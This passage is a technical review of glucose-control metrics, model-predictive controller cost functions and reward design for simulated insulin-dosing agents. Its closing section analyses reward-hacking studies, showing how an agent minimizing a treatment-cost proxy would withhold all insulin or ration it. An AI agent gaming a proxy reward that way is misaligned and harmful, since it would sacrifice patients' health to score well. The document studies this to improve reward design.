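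It is still unclear why more patients in the intensive group died. Hypoglycaemia is an obvious possible cause, since 10.5% of the intensive group had a low that needed medical help, compared with 3.5% of the standard group. Patients who had severe lows were also more likely to die, whichever group they were in. But among patients who had had a severe low, the death rate was lower in the intensive group than in the standard group, which is hard to explain if lows caused most of the extra deaths. Frailty may instead make patients prone to both severe lows and death.

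Later analysis found that the extra deaths occurred mainly among patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment. Patients whose HbA1c dropped quickly did comparatively well, so the speed of the change probably doesn't explain the deaths, even though median HbA1c in the intensive group fell from 8.1% to 6.7% within four months. The pattern suggests that continuing to add drugs was dangerous for patients who did not respond to them, though these patients may also have been sicker in ways that the researchers didn't measure.

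The drugs could also have contributed. The intensive group took more of them, in more combinations, and 28% of its patients gained over 10 kilograms, compared with 14% of the standard group. The researchers could not trace the deaths to any one drug. The difference in deaths could also be due to chance, since the lower end of its confidence interval is 1%.

ACCORD provides little direct evidence about type 1 diabetes. Its patients were decades older than those in the DCCT, which had excluded people with high blood pressure or cardiovascular disease, and they took many drugs that people with type 1 diabetes don't normally use. Unlike in ACCORD, fewer patients died in the DCCT's intensive group than in its conventional group (43 compared with 64, after an average of 27 years). ACCORD is still relevant because it shows that a treatment can improve a validated surrogate and still harm patients,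 and because an agent free to choose any dose may lower glucose in ways that neither trial tested.

### Two days with the same average

HbA1c reflects average glucose, so it can't show how glucose varied around that average. The table compares two invented days. Patient A spends 20 hours at 144 mg/dL and 4 hours at 204. Patient B spends 20 hours at 155, 2 hours at 52 and 2 hours at 246.

| Measure | Patient A | Patient B |
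|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 154 mg/dL | 154 mg/dL |
| HbA1c, if every day were the same | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Time in range | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0% | 8.3% |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 16.7% | 8.3% |

Both patients would have the median HbA1c of the DCCT's intensive group, but Patient B spends two hours a day at a clinically serious low. Time in range doesn't distinguish them either, because it counts an hour at 52 mg/dL the same as an hour at 204 mg/dL. The Magni risk index does distinguish them, averaging 1.3 for Patient A and 6.2 for Patient B.

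Time in range can differ between patients with the same average glucose, so it carries some information that HbA1c lacks. But neither measure shows Patient B's lows without a separate figure for time below range.

### Targets for time in range

An international panel of diabetes specialists published the usual targets in 2019. For most adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, they are:

| Glucose | Target share of the day | Time per day |
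|---|---|---|
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% | More than 16 hours 48 minutes |
| Below 70 mg/dL | Less than 4% | Less than 58 minutes |
| Below 54 mg/dL | Less than 1% | Less than 14 minutes |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Less than 25% | Less than 6 hours |
| Above 250 mg/dL | Less than 5% | Less than 72 minutes |

Time below 54 mg/dL counts towards the limit for time below 70, and time above 250 counts towards the limit for time above 180. Patient A meets every target, and Patient B meets all but the two for low glucose. For older or frail patients, the panel lowered the target for time in range to 50% and the limit for time below 70 to 1%, because a low is more dangerous for them than a moderate high.

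The panel's limits are much stricter for lows than for highs, and a controller must meet all of them. It can't make up for two hours of hypoglycaemia with extra time in range, as it could if a reward combined the two into one number.

### Evidence that time in range predicts complications

The DCCT predated continuous glucose monitors, but its patients measured their glucose seven times in one day every three months. In 2019 Roy Beck and colleagues used these readings to estimate each patient's time in range. For every 10 percentage points less time in range, the rate of worsening retinopathy was 64% higher and the rate of early kidney damage was 40% higher.

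These strong associations don't show that time in range adds anything to HbA1c. Patients with lower average glucose usually spend more time in range, so both measures will predict complications even if only one of them matters. *Increased Derived Time in Range Is Associated with Reduced Risk of Major* addresses this with data from DEVOTE, a trial in type 2 diabetes. Patients with more time in range had fewer major cardiovascular events, severe lows and small-vessel complications, and the association remained when the researchers adjusted for HbA1c. They suggest that time in range may be as good an indicator of risk as HbA1c.

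That conclusion is plausible but goes somewhat beyond the data. The researchers estimated time in range from eight fingerstick readings in a day, whereas a sensor that reads every five minutes takes 288. They also analysed the data after the trial ended, and patients who spend more time in range may be healthier or follow their treatment more closely. To show that time in range is a surrogate in its own right, researchers would have to raise it in a trial while keeping HbA1c the same, and then find fewer complications.

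Time in range also has practical advantages over HbA1c. A glucose monitor can show a change within days, while the FDA recommends at least 12 weeks of stable dosing before an HbA1c test. This is one reason researchers prefer time in range for simulator studies, whose test runs often last two weeks or less. Patients can also act on time in range, because the sensor record shows when their glucose left the range.

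The measure also depends on the sensor, because sensors differ in accuracy at low glucose. The FDA therefore recommends using a single sensor model throughout a drug's development.

### What regulators accept

In its 2023 draft guidance, the FDA does not accept time in range as the main endpoint for a claim that a drug improves glucose control, because nobody has established it as a surrogate for a clinical outcome. The agency will consider including time-in-range results on a drug's label if the drug has already shown a benefit on HbA1c or hypoglycaemia. The FDA's *Submitting Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data in Clinical Trials* (2026) still refers to that guidance as a draft. The 2026 document covers how companies should format sensor data and report missing readings. It leaves endpoint definitions to each trial and doesn't cover closed-loop systems.

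The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on clinical investigation of medicinal products in the treatment or prevention* (2023), in force since January 2024, also recommends HbA1c as the main endpoint and treats time in range as secondary. It gives time in range slightly more weight than the FDA does. A company that claims its insulin is better because it reduces glucose swings after meals can support the claim with an improvement in time in range.

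Both documents concern drugs, and the EMA's explicitly excludes insulin pumps. An artificial pancreas is a device, and the FDA reviews devices separately. Pink Sheet's *Diabetes Endpoints, CV Requirements Get Special Handling At FDA-Patient Meeting* reports that patient groups urged the agency's drug reviewers to catch up with its device reviewers and look beyond HbA1c. The position on drugs therefore indicates how strong the evidence is, but it does not bar a closed-loop trial from using time in range.

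Some rules for drug trials would also help experimenters who score dosing agents. A company that claims its drug causes less hypoglycaemia has to show that HbA1c stayed about the same, with an estimated difference of no more than 0.1 percentage points. Without that rule, the company could reduce hypoglycaemia by letting glucose run higher, and an agent whose score counts only hypoglycaemia can do the same. Neither agency accepts a lower insulin dose as a benefit on its own, which matters for experiments that penalise insulin use. The EMA warns that giving less insulin to patients who make none could increase the risk of ketoacidosis.

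Glucose measures also leave out the daily work of treatment. The EMA recommends asking patients about their quality of life, and the FDA is open to endpoints such as fewer injections a day. In Fox and colleagues' experiments, the agent that received automatic meal boluses had much lower risk than the one that worked without meal reports, but a real user would have to count carbohydrates at every meal. Someone choosing between the two would want to weigh that work, which a glucose score doesn't measure, against the better glucose.

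### A reporting example from 2025

Readers of a summary can easily mistake a high time in range for safe control. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, tested a controller called TSODE in simglucose. Its learning component proposes a dose, a neural network forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes, and a safety filter reduces or blocks doses that seem likely to cause low glucose. The abstract reports 87.9% time in range "with less than 10% time below 70 mg/dL".

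The consensus limit for time below 70 mg/dL is 4%, so "less than 10%" could mean more than twice the limit. One of the three virtual adults in the test was below 70 for more than twice the limit, and another for nearly twice the limit. The table gives Liu and colleagues' 14-day averages, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Virtual adult | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Minutes below 70 per day | Time above 180 mg/dL |
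|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 84.6% | 9.1% | 131 | 6.3% |
| 002 | 87.8% | 7.6% | 109 | 4.6% |
| 005 | 91.3% | 1.7% | 24 | 7.0% |

Liu and colleagues state in their conclusion that the average time below 70 was 6.1%, or 88 minutes a day. They do not report time below 54, so a reader can't tell how many of the lows were serious. They plot a sample day for adult 001 with 100% time in range and no lows, but this patient averaged more than two hours a day below 70.

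TSODE did better than the controllers that Liu and colleagues compared it with. The same patients spent between 10% and 25% of the time below 70 mg/dL under a PID controller, and between 11% and 26% under a version of the learned controller without the neural forecasts. But these figures are also far above the consensus limit, so outperforming those controllers is weak evidence that TSODE is safe.

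The remaining lows may come partly from the 30-minute forecast, which ends well before insulin has its strongest effect. The controller also skips the forecast check when glucose is high and rising, which is when it is likely to give large doses.

Liu and colleagues trained the controller on the other two patients and tested it on adult 005, so the results for adult 005 matter most for whether it works on new patients. The text reports 88.9% of time in range and 3.8% below 70 mg/dL, but the table reports 91.3% and 1.7%. The text also compares these figures with other controllers' results that the table lists under adult 001. Both figures for time below 70 mg/dL are within the 4% limit, but one patient is too few to support a general claim about new patients.

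All three virtual adults spent 7% of the time or less above 180 mg/dL, when the consensus allows up to 25%. The controller could therefore have let glucose run somewhat higher to avoid lows and might still have met every target. Fox and colleagues' closed-loop agent did roughly this. Its median time in range was only 72.7%, but its median time below 70 mg/dL was 0.73%, well within the limit. It narrowly missed the target for high glucose, with 26.2% of the time above 180. The two studies used different patients and meals, so these figures aren't enough to tell which controller is better. But ranking by time in range alone would put TSODE 15 percentage points ahead, even though the typical patient under Fox and colleagues' agent spent about an eighth as much time in hypoglycaemia.

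## How model-predictive controllers set the cost of high and low glucose

Model-predictive control (MPC) picks insulin doses by minimizing a cost function that engineers write by hand. Like a reward, the cost has to weigh low glucose against high glucose. Engineers were refining such costs before anyone tried deep reinforcement learning on insulin dosing, and several of the terms they added are missing from the rewards that researchers commonly use in simglucose.

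### One control cycle

Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues (2022), in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy*, adapt an existing controller that earlier clinical trials had tested in adults and adolescents. Every five minutes, the controller goes through the same cycle:

1. It estimates the patient's state from the sensor readings and past doses. The state is three successive glucose values, measured relative to a reference of 110 mg/dL.
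2. It forecasts glucose over the next 45 minutes for each plan it considers.
3. It finds the plan with the lowest cost. A plan consists of five doses over 25 minutes, followed by a return to basal insulin.
4. It delivers the first dose and discards the other four.
5. It takes a new sensor reading and starts again.

Repeating the cycle limits the damage from a bad forecast, because the controller corrects the forecast at the next reading. The forecasting model is linear and far simpler than the UVA/Padova equations, so that the controller can solve the problem in real time. The model leaves out meals, which the patient announces and covers with a separate bolus.

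### From a target to a zone

The simplest cost penalizes the squared distance from a glucose target. *Model Predictive Control (MPC) of an Artificial Pancreas with Data-Driven Learning* (2023) uses

J = Σ (Ĝ_j − G_target)² + 10·Σ (u_j − u_basal)²

where Ĝ_j is the forecast glucose at step j, u_j is the planned insulin and u_basal is the patient's basal insulin. The second sum keeps the controller from making large changes in insulin to remove small errors in glucose. The forecast covers two hours. The target is 110 mg/dL by day and 125 from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., because a low at night is especially dangerous.

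With a single target, the controller adjusts insulin for every small deviation, including those caused by sensor noise. Zone-MPC instead sets the penalty to zero anywhere inside a glucose zone. In the standard version that Ozaslan and colleagues started from, the zone is 90 to 120 mg/dL by day and 100 to 120 mg/dL at night. *Periodic-Zone Model Predictive Control for Diurnal Closed-Loop Operation of an Artificial Pancreas* (Gondhalekar, Dassau and colleagues, 2013) introduced zones that change with the time of day to make overnight control safer. According to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a review of controllers that work without meal announcements, a zone also reduces pump activity and power use.

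Zone-MPC penalizes a glucose forecast in proportion to the square of its distance from the target zone, which a time-in-range reward does not do, so it penalizes a forecast of 50 mg/dL much more than one of 80 mg/dL.

### Unequal penalties for lows and highs

Squared distance from a target glucose level has the same fault in a cost function as in a reward, because it penalizes a low no more than an equally distant high. Many designers therefore multiply the penalty for predicted lows by a number greater than one.

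An example with two possible doses shows how this changes the controller's choice. It builds on the cost in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, which describes a tool that suggests correction doses two hours after a meal. That cost is the squared difference between forecast glucose and 120 mg/dL, plus ten times the square of the dose. In the example, a patient is at 220 mg/dL and would stay there without more insulin. Each unit lowers their glucose by 10 mg/dL after one hour, 30 after two and 40 after three. The controller can give 2 units or 4, and it adds up the penalties for the three hourly forecasts.

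| | 2 units | 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose after 1, 2 and 3 hours (mg/dL) | 200, 160, 140 | 180, 100, 60 |
| Penalty for forecasts above 120 | 8,400 | 3,600 |
| Penalty for forecasts below 120, before weighting | 0 | 4,000 |
| Penalty for the dose | 40 | 160 |
| Total cost if lows and highs count equally | 8,440 | 7,760 |
| Total cost if lows count double | 8,440 | 11,760 |

If high and low glucose are penalised equally, the controller gives 4 units of insulin and causes hypoglycaemia in the third hour. Doubling the penalty for low glucose reduces the dose to 2 units. The controller switches between these doses when the penalty for low glucose is about 1.2 times the penalty for high glucose.

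*Data-Driven Robust Control for Type 1 Diabetes Under Meal and Exercise Uncertainties* (2017) tested this ratio in a simulated scenario that tends to cause lows. Some minor hypoglycaemic episodes occurred with a ratio of 1, and none occurred with a ratio of 2 or 4.

The ratio helps only if the forecast is long enough to include the low. If the forecast in the example stopped after two hours, lows would have to count almost 11 times as much as highs before the controller chose 2 units. If it stopped after one hour, no ratio would change the choice, because glucose would still be above target under both doses. This is a concern for zone-MPC because its 45-minute forecast ends before insulin has its strongest effect.

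### A penalty on insulin above basal

Zone-MPC also penalizes insulin directly, which discourages overdosing even when the resulting low would come after the end of the forecast. The penalty has different weights above and below the basal rate, an approach that Gondhalekar, Dassau and Doyle (2016) developed in *Periodic zone-MPC with asymmetric costs for outpatient-ready safety of an artificial pancreas*. Ozaslan and colleagues use

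6,500·(insulin above basal)² + 100·(insulin below basal)²

for each planned dose, in units of insulin per five-minute step. Giving 0.1 units more than basal costs 65, as much as a forecast reading 8 mg/dL below the zone. Giving 0.1 units less costs 1. The controller can therefore cut insulin quickly but needs a strong reason to add it.

Penalizing increases and decreases in insulin equally can worsen glucose control. *In-silico evaluation of an artificial pancreas achieving automatic glycemic control* describes a predictive controller with a penalty on changes in the infusion rate. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight to 2, time in range fell to 60% and the risk of low glucose rose quickly, probably because a pump that is slow to increase insulin after a meal is also slow to reduce it afterwards. The researchers then lowered the weight whenever glucose was rising sharply and raised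 it when glucose was falling gradually. With that change, time in range averaged 83.5% across nine virtual patients.

### How fast glucose is moving

Zone-MPC includes a velocity penalty on rising glucose so that the controller responds sooner to a meal. In the standard version, this penalty is larger between 140 and 180 mg/dL. Above 180 mg/dL, the extra weight is unnecessary because the penalty for being outside the zone is already large.

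When glucose is falling, a fixed penalty can lead to too much insulin. A patient at 200 mg/dL whose glucose is dropping quickly is still above the zone, so the controller keeps favouring more insulin, which may act after glucose has returned to normal. *Velocity-weighting model predictive control of an artificial pancreas*, a patent, reduces the penalty for high glucose towards zero as glucose falls faster. The patent distinguishes this from the velocity penalty, which gives an "extra kick" when glucose is rising but does not make the controller back off when it is falling.

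*Adaptive Zone Model Predictive Control of Artificial Pancreas* also makes the penalties on insulin depend on the glucose level and its rate of change. In simulation, this improved control after unannounced meals without increasing the risk of low glucose, and made little difference after announced meals.

### Limits on active insulin

The remaining danger is insulin stacking, which occurs when a controller gives more insulin before earlier doses have finished working. Zone-MPC prevents this with a hard limit that every plan must obey, however low its cost. The controller uses the correction-dose formula to calculate how much insulin would bring glucose back to the reference, then subtracts the insulin on board, its estimate of the insulin still active from earlier doses. If the result is positive, the controller may deliver up to that much insulin on top of basal. Otherwise, it may deliver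 no more than basal.

The patient in the example is at 220 mg/dL, so with a reference of 120 and a correction factor of 40, the insulin needed is 2.5 units. The limit rules out the 4-unit dose at any penalty ratio, even with no other insulin active. If 1.5 units were still active from an earlier bolus, the controller could add at most 1 unit to the basal dose.

The limit is only as accurate as the estimate of active insulin and the patient's correction factor. The standard version assumes that a meal bolus acts for four hours. Ozaslan and colleagues shortened this to three hours for pregnancy so that the controller could respond sooner to high glucose after a meal.

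A reinforcement learning reward may not need all these terms. An agent that sums rewards over several hours can learn from later lows that stacking insulin doses is dangerous, while a controller with a 45-minute forecast needs that knowledge built in. The terms are still a useful checklist for a designer whose reward scores only current glucose, especially if the agent heavily discounts later readings.

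### Tuning the weights

Designers choose the weights by searching for good scores in a simulator. Ozaslan and colleagues used clinical knowledge and trial and error to adjust theirs until one group of settings worked for all ten virtual adults in 13 scenarios, which varied the patients' insulin sensitivity, starting glucose and prescribed doses. The target range for pregnancy is 63 to 140 mg/dL, lower than the usual one. The table gives averages across the scenarios.

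| Controller | Time in pregnancy range | Time below 63 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard zone-MPC | 70.6% | 0.5% |
| With a lower zone and reference | 76.5% | 0.6% |
| With all changes for pregnancy | 80.8% | 0.8% |

More than half of the improvement came from lowering the zone and reference. The rest came from changes such as larger correction boluses and the shorter assumed duration of insulin. The abstract reports 3.5% of time below 63 mg/dL for the final version, but the individual scenario results average 0.8%.

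The final controller did badly in one scenario, which isn't apparent from the average. When patients started at 60 mg/dL and were unusually sensitive to insulin, time below 63 mg/dL rose from 4.0% with the standard controller to 6.8% with the final one, above the recommended limit of 4%. Ozaslan and colleagues treated this scenario as a stress test and accepted weaker results in it, which is reasonable for a rare combination of problems. The result also shows that tighter control can increase time with low glucose in patients who are already prone to lows.

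Settings that suit a whole group may be too cautious for some of its members. Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri (2026), in *Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery*, therefore adjust an MPC system to each patient while it runs. They change two settings: the baseline insulin rate and how cautious the controller is about stacking. The system varies both slightly from day to day, estimates which direction lowers the patient's daily risk, and moves that way. The daily risk is

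J = low-glucose risk + ⅓·high-glucose risk + (number of sugar treatments)^1.65

The two glucose terms are versions of Kovatchev's indices. With high glucose weighted at one third, his formula would penalize 50 mg/dL about nine times as heavily as 180 mg/dL. This ratio is between those of the original index and the Magni risk.

The last term covers a harm that glucose readings can miss. If a controller gives too much insulin and the patient eats sugar in time, the glucose record may look good even though the patient had to correct the controller's error. One such treatment in a day adds 1 to the cost, and four add almost 10. Training an agent only on glucose does not discourage it from relying on these treatments, provided that the simulated patient eats to treat lows.

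Kashani and colleagues tested their method on 100 virtual adults with varying meals and insulin sensitivity. After 17 weeks, time in range was 71.2% with adaptation and 67.5% without. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.45% with adaptation and 1.44% without. An existing method that only scales total insulin left time in range at 67.7% but reduced time below 70 to 0.99%. Which method is better depends on how much an hour of high glucose should count against a few minutes of low glucose, and setting the cost function requires the same judgement.

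### Evidence from patients

Clinical trials support automated insulin delivery as a whole more clearly than they support any one cost term. *Artificial pancreas treatment for outpatients with type 1 diabetes*, a meta-analysis of randomized trials, found that the systems increased time near normal glucose and reduced lows and highs across all the types it examined. Royston and colleagues likewise report gains in time in range for complete systems, with their sensors, pumps and meal boluses.

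In a trial of a version of zone-MPC with both velocity terms, HbA1c improved but average glucose did not clearly improve. Engineers later developed further changes to the controller. Researchers would have to compare two controllers that differ only in the velocity terms to find out how much those terms help patients.

### What MPC shares with learned policies

An MPC controller has less opportunity than a learned agent to exploit a badly written cost, because it searches only over the next few doses and hard limits exclude the most dangerous ones. Over thousands of simulated days, a learned agent can learn to avoid future penalties by ending a run early. A controller with a 45-minute horizon would rarely find such a strategy, and the insulin limit would block many of the doses needed to carry it out.

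Model error remains a problem because the controller minimizes the cost of the glucose it predicts, and the patient may respond differently. If the patient becomes more sensitive to insulin than the model predicts, a plan with a low predicted cost can cause hypoglycemia. To address this, Licini, Santos and colleagues (2026) tighten the controller's limits according to the uncertainty in its estimate of the patient's state.

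MPC can also be overfitted to a simulator. Kashani and colleagues write that developers commonly search exhaustively for the settings that work best on UVA/Padova's virtual patients. The settings they choose may depend on errors in the simulator, even though the controller itself doesn't train on it.

*Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared MPC with learned policies in simglucose. Its controller uses a neural network to forecast glucose an hour ahead. The cost function has separate weights for glucose below 70 and above 180 mg/dL, plus penalties for large doses and for changes in dose. The controller tests each plan under random disturbances and gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Doing this and penalizing uncertain forecasts raised time in range by 2.8 percentage points and cut time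 below range by 2.3 points, compared with judging plans by their average cost.

Across ten virtual patients, the controller achieved 77.6% time in range and 3.8% below 70. An agent trained with proximal policy optimization spent only 23.9% of the time in range, and one trained with TD3 spent 34.7% below 70. Soft actor-critic had about the same time in range as MPC, but the comparison of time below range is less clear because Zhang and colleagues report both a 10-point and a 22-point advantage for MPC. The agents' poor results may also be due more to how they were trained than to reinforcement learning itself, since Fox and colleagues' soft actor-critic agent spent a median of less than 1% of the time below 70.

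In the same study, a safety layer limited the size of each dose and how fast doses could change. In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, it altered every dose the planner proposed, by an average of 1.7 units. Some of these changes may be harmless, because the planner scores each plan after applying the limits and so doesn't penalise plans for exceeding them. But the limits, which were the same for all patients, still affected treatment alongside the cost function. Even with them in place, the worst-affected fifth of patients spent 11% of the time below 70 mg/dL, and 37% when 5% of sensor readings were missing.

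### Combining MPC with reinforcement learning

Some researchers use MPC as a fallback for a learned policy. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train several versions of a soft actor-critic agent and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the situation is unfamiliar. The final dose is a weighted average:

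dose = (a_RL·v_MPC + a_MPC·v_RL) / (v_MPC + v_RL)

Here a_RL and a_MPC are the two proposed doses, v_RL is the variance of the learned policy, and v_MPC is a fixed variance the designers choose for MPC. Suppose MPC proposes 1 unit and the learned policy proposes 2. The patient gets 1.8 units if v_RL is a quarter of v_MPC, and 1.2 units if it is four times v_MPC.

Lv and colleagues tested the hybrid on ten virtual adults, using a zone-MPC controller with velocity terms. The first two rows of the table show results for agents trained fully on each patient. The last row shows results for agents trained on other patients and then adapted to a new patient with about six days of that patient's data. The patients did not announce their meals, and the agents' training did not include the large meals.

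| Test | Time in range: MPC | Learned policy | Hybrid | Time below 70: MPC | Learned policy | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meals | 77.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Large meals | 57.8% | 60.3% | 62.0% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Large meals, little patient data | 57.8% | 51.5% | 59.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% | 0.1% |

The last row is the best evidence for the hybrid, which avoided the learned policy's frequent lows while keeping slightly more time in range than MPC. The method would not help if all versions of the agent made the same mistake, because they would agree with one another and outweigh MPC. A flawed reward could easily cause this, since every version trains on it.

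Lv and colleagues also borrowed the zone idea for their reward, which is highest between 100 and 140 mg/dL. The resulting agent kept glucose in range 83.5% of the time, with 0.3% of the time below 70 mg/dL. The figures were 82.7% and 0.8% for agents trained on Kovatchev's risk, and 76.4% and 0.4% for those trained on Magni risk. The printed reward formula seems to lack a division by 100. Without it, the reward is about −99 just above 54 mg/dL and 0 just below, so an agent could earn more reward by lowering glucose that is already low. With the division, the reward falls smoothly to 0 at 54 mg/dL.

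Zhang and colleagues tried a different combination, using a learned policy to generate plans but still using the MPC cost to choose between them. Average time in range fell slightly, from 77.5% to 76%, but time below range among the worst-affected patients fell from 11% to 6.7%. The study had only ten virtual patients, so the worst-affected group is very small and the improvement needs to be confirmed with more patients.

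Reinforcement learning can also adjust the settings of a conventional controller, which still does the dosing. In *Long-Term Adaptation of Closed-Loop Glucose Regulation Via Reinforcement Learning Tools*, Serafini, Rosales and Garelli used it to raise or lower the limit on active insulin by up to 10% at a time. Their controller is related to MPC and also minimizes a quadratic cost. Each adjustment followed a ten-hour simulation that represented a week of treatment. The agent received −2 if glucose was below 70 mg/dL more than 2.5% of the time. If not, it received −1 if glucose was above 180 mg/dL more than 20% of the time, and +10 otherwise.

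Serafini and colleagues compared the agent with a simple rule that changed the limit by 5% whenever lows or highs exceeded the same thresholds. Over 16 simulated weeks, the agent eliminated lows in eight of ten virtual adults, but one of the other two spent 9.3% of the time below 70, compared with 1.5% under the rule. Average time above 180 rose from 9.3% to 14.4%, and one patient spent 77% of a simulated week above 180.

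Serafini and colleagues attribute the extra highs to a reward that focuses mainly on lows. The reward is also −1 whether a patient spends 21% or 77% of the week above 180, so once time above 180 crosses the threshold, that week's reward gives the agent no incentive to limit it. A penalty that grew with time above 180, as the MPC penalty grows with distance from the zone, would provide that incentive.

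## Pairing a health-risk reward with a treatment-cost reward

Designers of predictive controllers combine all their objectives in one cost function. Researchers who study reward hacking need two functions that can conflict, and for glucose they have used a health-risk score and the price of treatment. Pan and colleagues train an agent on risk and judge it by price. Two later papers on the same environment, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), describe the reverse, training on price and judging by risk.

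### The cost formula

Pan and colleagues take the viewpoint of a patient with little money, who may prefer the cheapest treatment plan to the safest one. For this patient, the true reward is the negative of

expected cost = $1,350 × V + $0.32 × U

where V is the expected number of emergency visits for hypoglycaemia and U is the number of units of insulin. The price of a visit comes from a 2016 study of severe hypoglycaemia in high-risk adults, and the price of insulin from a 2020 comparison of 23 brands.

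At these prices, one visit costs the same as about 4,200 units of insulin (1,350 / 0.32). The virtual patients in simglucose need roughly 16 to 68 units a day, so a visit costs the same as two to nine months of insulin.

The formula uses an expected number of visits because actual visits are rare. Suppose a patient uses 40 units a day and averages one visit a year. A 20-day run would cost $256 about 95% of the time and $1,606 otherwise. An agent would learn slowly from a bill that jumps this way. The expected number of visits can instead rise a little with every low reading.

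The paper doesn't print the rule that turns glucose into an expected number of visits. Even with both prices fixed, that rule determines whether lows dominate the total cost or hardly affect it. If an hour below 54 mg/dL led to a visit one time in 100, that hour would add $13.50 to the expected cost, the price of 42 units of insulin. At one time in 10,000, it would add less than the price of half a unit.

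The formula also does not specify who pays. A poor patient's bill depends on their insurance, which may cover visits and insulin differently. If the patient paid full price for insulin but only $135 of each visit, a visit would cost them the same as 422 units of insulin, a tenth of the original figure.

### Opposite descriptions of one pair

The table compares how the three papers describe the rewards.

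| Paper | Trained on (proxy) | Judged by (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Glycaemic risk | Cost of hospital visits and insulin |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Cost of insulin | Health risk |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | Cost of insulin and hospital visits | Health risk |

Part of the confusion may start in the first paper. Pan and colleagues' table of environments lists the glucose objective as "minimize health risk". For the other environments, that column describes the true reward, so a reader could conclude that health risk is the true reward here too. But the same row describes the proxy as "risk in place of cost", which means cost is the true reward. The main text also treats cost as the true reward and explains this at some length, so the objective entry is probably a mistake.

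The reversal in the later work is less likely to be a simple misreading, because Pan and colleagues thank Laidlaw for feedback on their paper. When Laidlaw and colleagues describe the glucose environment, they credit the earlier paper and don't mention the reversal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they use the same configurations as both earlier papers, which can't be true of the rewards as those papers describe them. All three papers may use the same cost function in code and differ only in which reward they train on and how fully they describe it.

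The papers also don't make clear which risk index they used. Pan and colleagues cite a 2000 paper by Kovatchev, but their environment comes from Fox and colleagues, who trained on Magni risk. The two later papers describe the index only as a standard measure of health risk. The choice of index would affect how far risk and cost diverge. Kovatchev's index is lowest at a lower glucose level than Magni's, so an agent trained on it has more reason to give insulin, and its treatment would probably cost more.

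Pan and colleagues describe their index as reflecting the likelihood of an acute hypoglycaemic episode, which fits only the low-glucose half of Kovatchev's index. They very probably used a full index that also penalizes high glucose. If only low glucose counted, an agent could get a perfect score by giving no insulin, but their larger networks gave more insulin than the smaller ones and achieved lower risk.

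### Where risk and cost disagree

A full risk index and the cost formula agree about low glucose, and they differ on everything else:

| Event | Health risk | Cost formula |
|---|---|---|
| Low glucose | Penalized | Penalized through hospital visits |
| High glucose | Penalized | Free |
| Insulin use | Free | $0.32 a unit |

An agent trained on the health-risk reward will give extra insulin to bring a patient from 200 mg/dL to 120, because this lowers the risk and the reward leaves out the price of insulin. The cost reward includes that price but leaves out the benefit of lower glucose, so treatment cost rises unless the agent also prevents some episodes of low glucose by timing its doses better.

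Pan and colleagues report that the larger networks' treatment cost more overall despite its lower risk. Under the formula, the larger networks therefore prevented less than one visit for every 4,200 extra units of insulin they gave. For example, an agent that gave 5 more units a day would spend an extra $584 a year and would have to prevent a visit every 2.3 years to offset that cost.

### The cheapest treatment when only lows cost money

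If only low glucose incurs a hospital cost, the best policy for a cost-minimizing agent is to withhold insulin completely, even though the figure of 4,200 units makes it look as if the agent should spend freely on insulin to keep patients out of hospital. Insulin causes the lows, so a virtual patient who gets none has rising glucose, and V and U are both zero. The total cost is then zero, and no policy can do better because neither term can be negative.

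This result doesn't depend on the price of a visit or on the rule that converts glucose into visits, as long as insulin costs something and high glucose doesn't. It also holds if the cost covers insulin alone, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' description. A penalty for ending the run above 1,000 mg/dL, like the one Fox and colleagues used, would at most make the agent give just enough insulin to stay below that level.

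A real patient without insulin would develop ketoacidosis and die. The formula includes no cost for death, and death ends the spending on insulin and hospital visits.

The code may use a different rule. If the expected number of visits rose with the full risk index, high glucose would cost money too, so withholding insulin could become expensive. Laidlaw and colleagues found that optimizing the cost took glucose far outside the healthy range, which suggests that high glucose adds little or no cost in their version.

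### A charge for ketoacidosis

An obvious repair is to add the cost of treating ketoacidosis:

expected cost = $1,350 × V + K × D + $0.32 × U

where D is the expected number of ketoacidosis episodes and K is the cost of each one. The following example compares three plans for a patient who needs 40 units a day. Apart from the two prices in the original formula, all of the figures are invented, and K starts at $1,350, the same as a visit for hypoglycaemia.

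| Plan | Insulin per day | Visits for lows | Ketoacidosis | Daily cost, lows only | Daily cost with ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insulin | 0 units | None | Every 3 days | $0.00 | $450.00 |
| Half dose | 20 units | None | Once a year | $6.40 | $10.10 |
| Full dose | 40 units | Once a year | None | $16.50 | $16.50 |

With the new charge, giving no insulin goes from the cheapest plan to by far the most expensive. Even a charge of $20 per episode would make the half dose cheaper than no insulin.

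The repair rules out a policy that kills the patient within days, but the agent now chooses the half dose over the full one and rations insulin for years. If the half dose leaves the patient's glucose at about 250 mg/dL, the corresponding HbA1c is 10.3%, well above even the conventional group's median in the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial. The formula still has no penalty for the complications that are likely to follow.

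A larger charge could also fix this, since the full dose becomes the cheapest plan once K exceeds about $3,690. That threshold assumes a half dose leads to ketoacidosis once a year, and it would double if ketoacidosis happened once every two years. The simulator can't provide the actual frequency because it doesn't model ketones.

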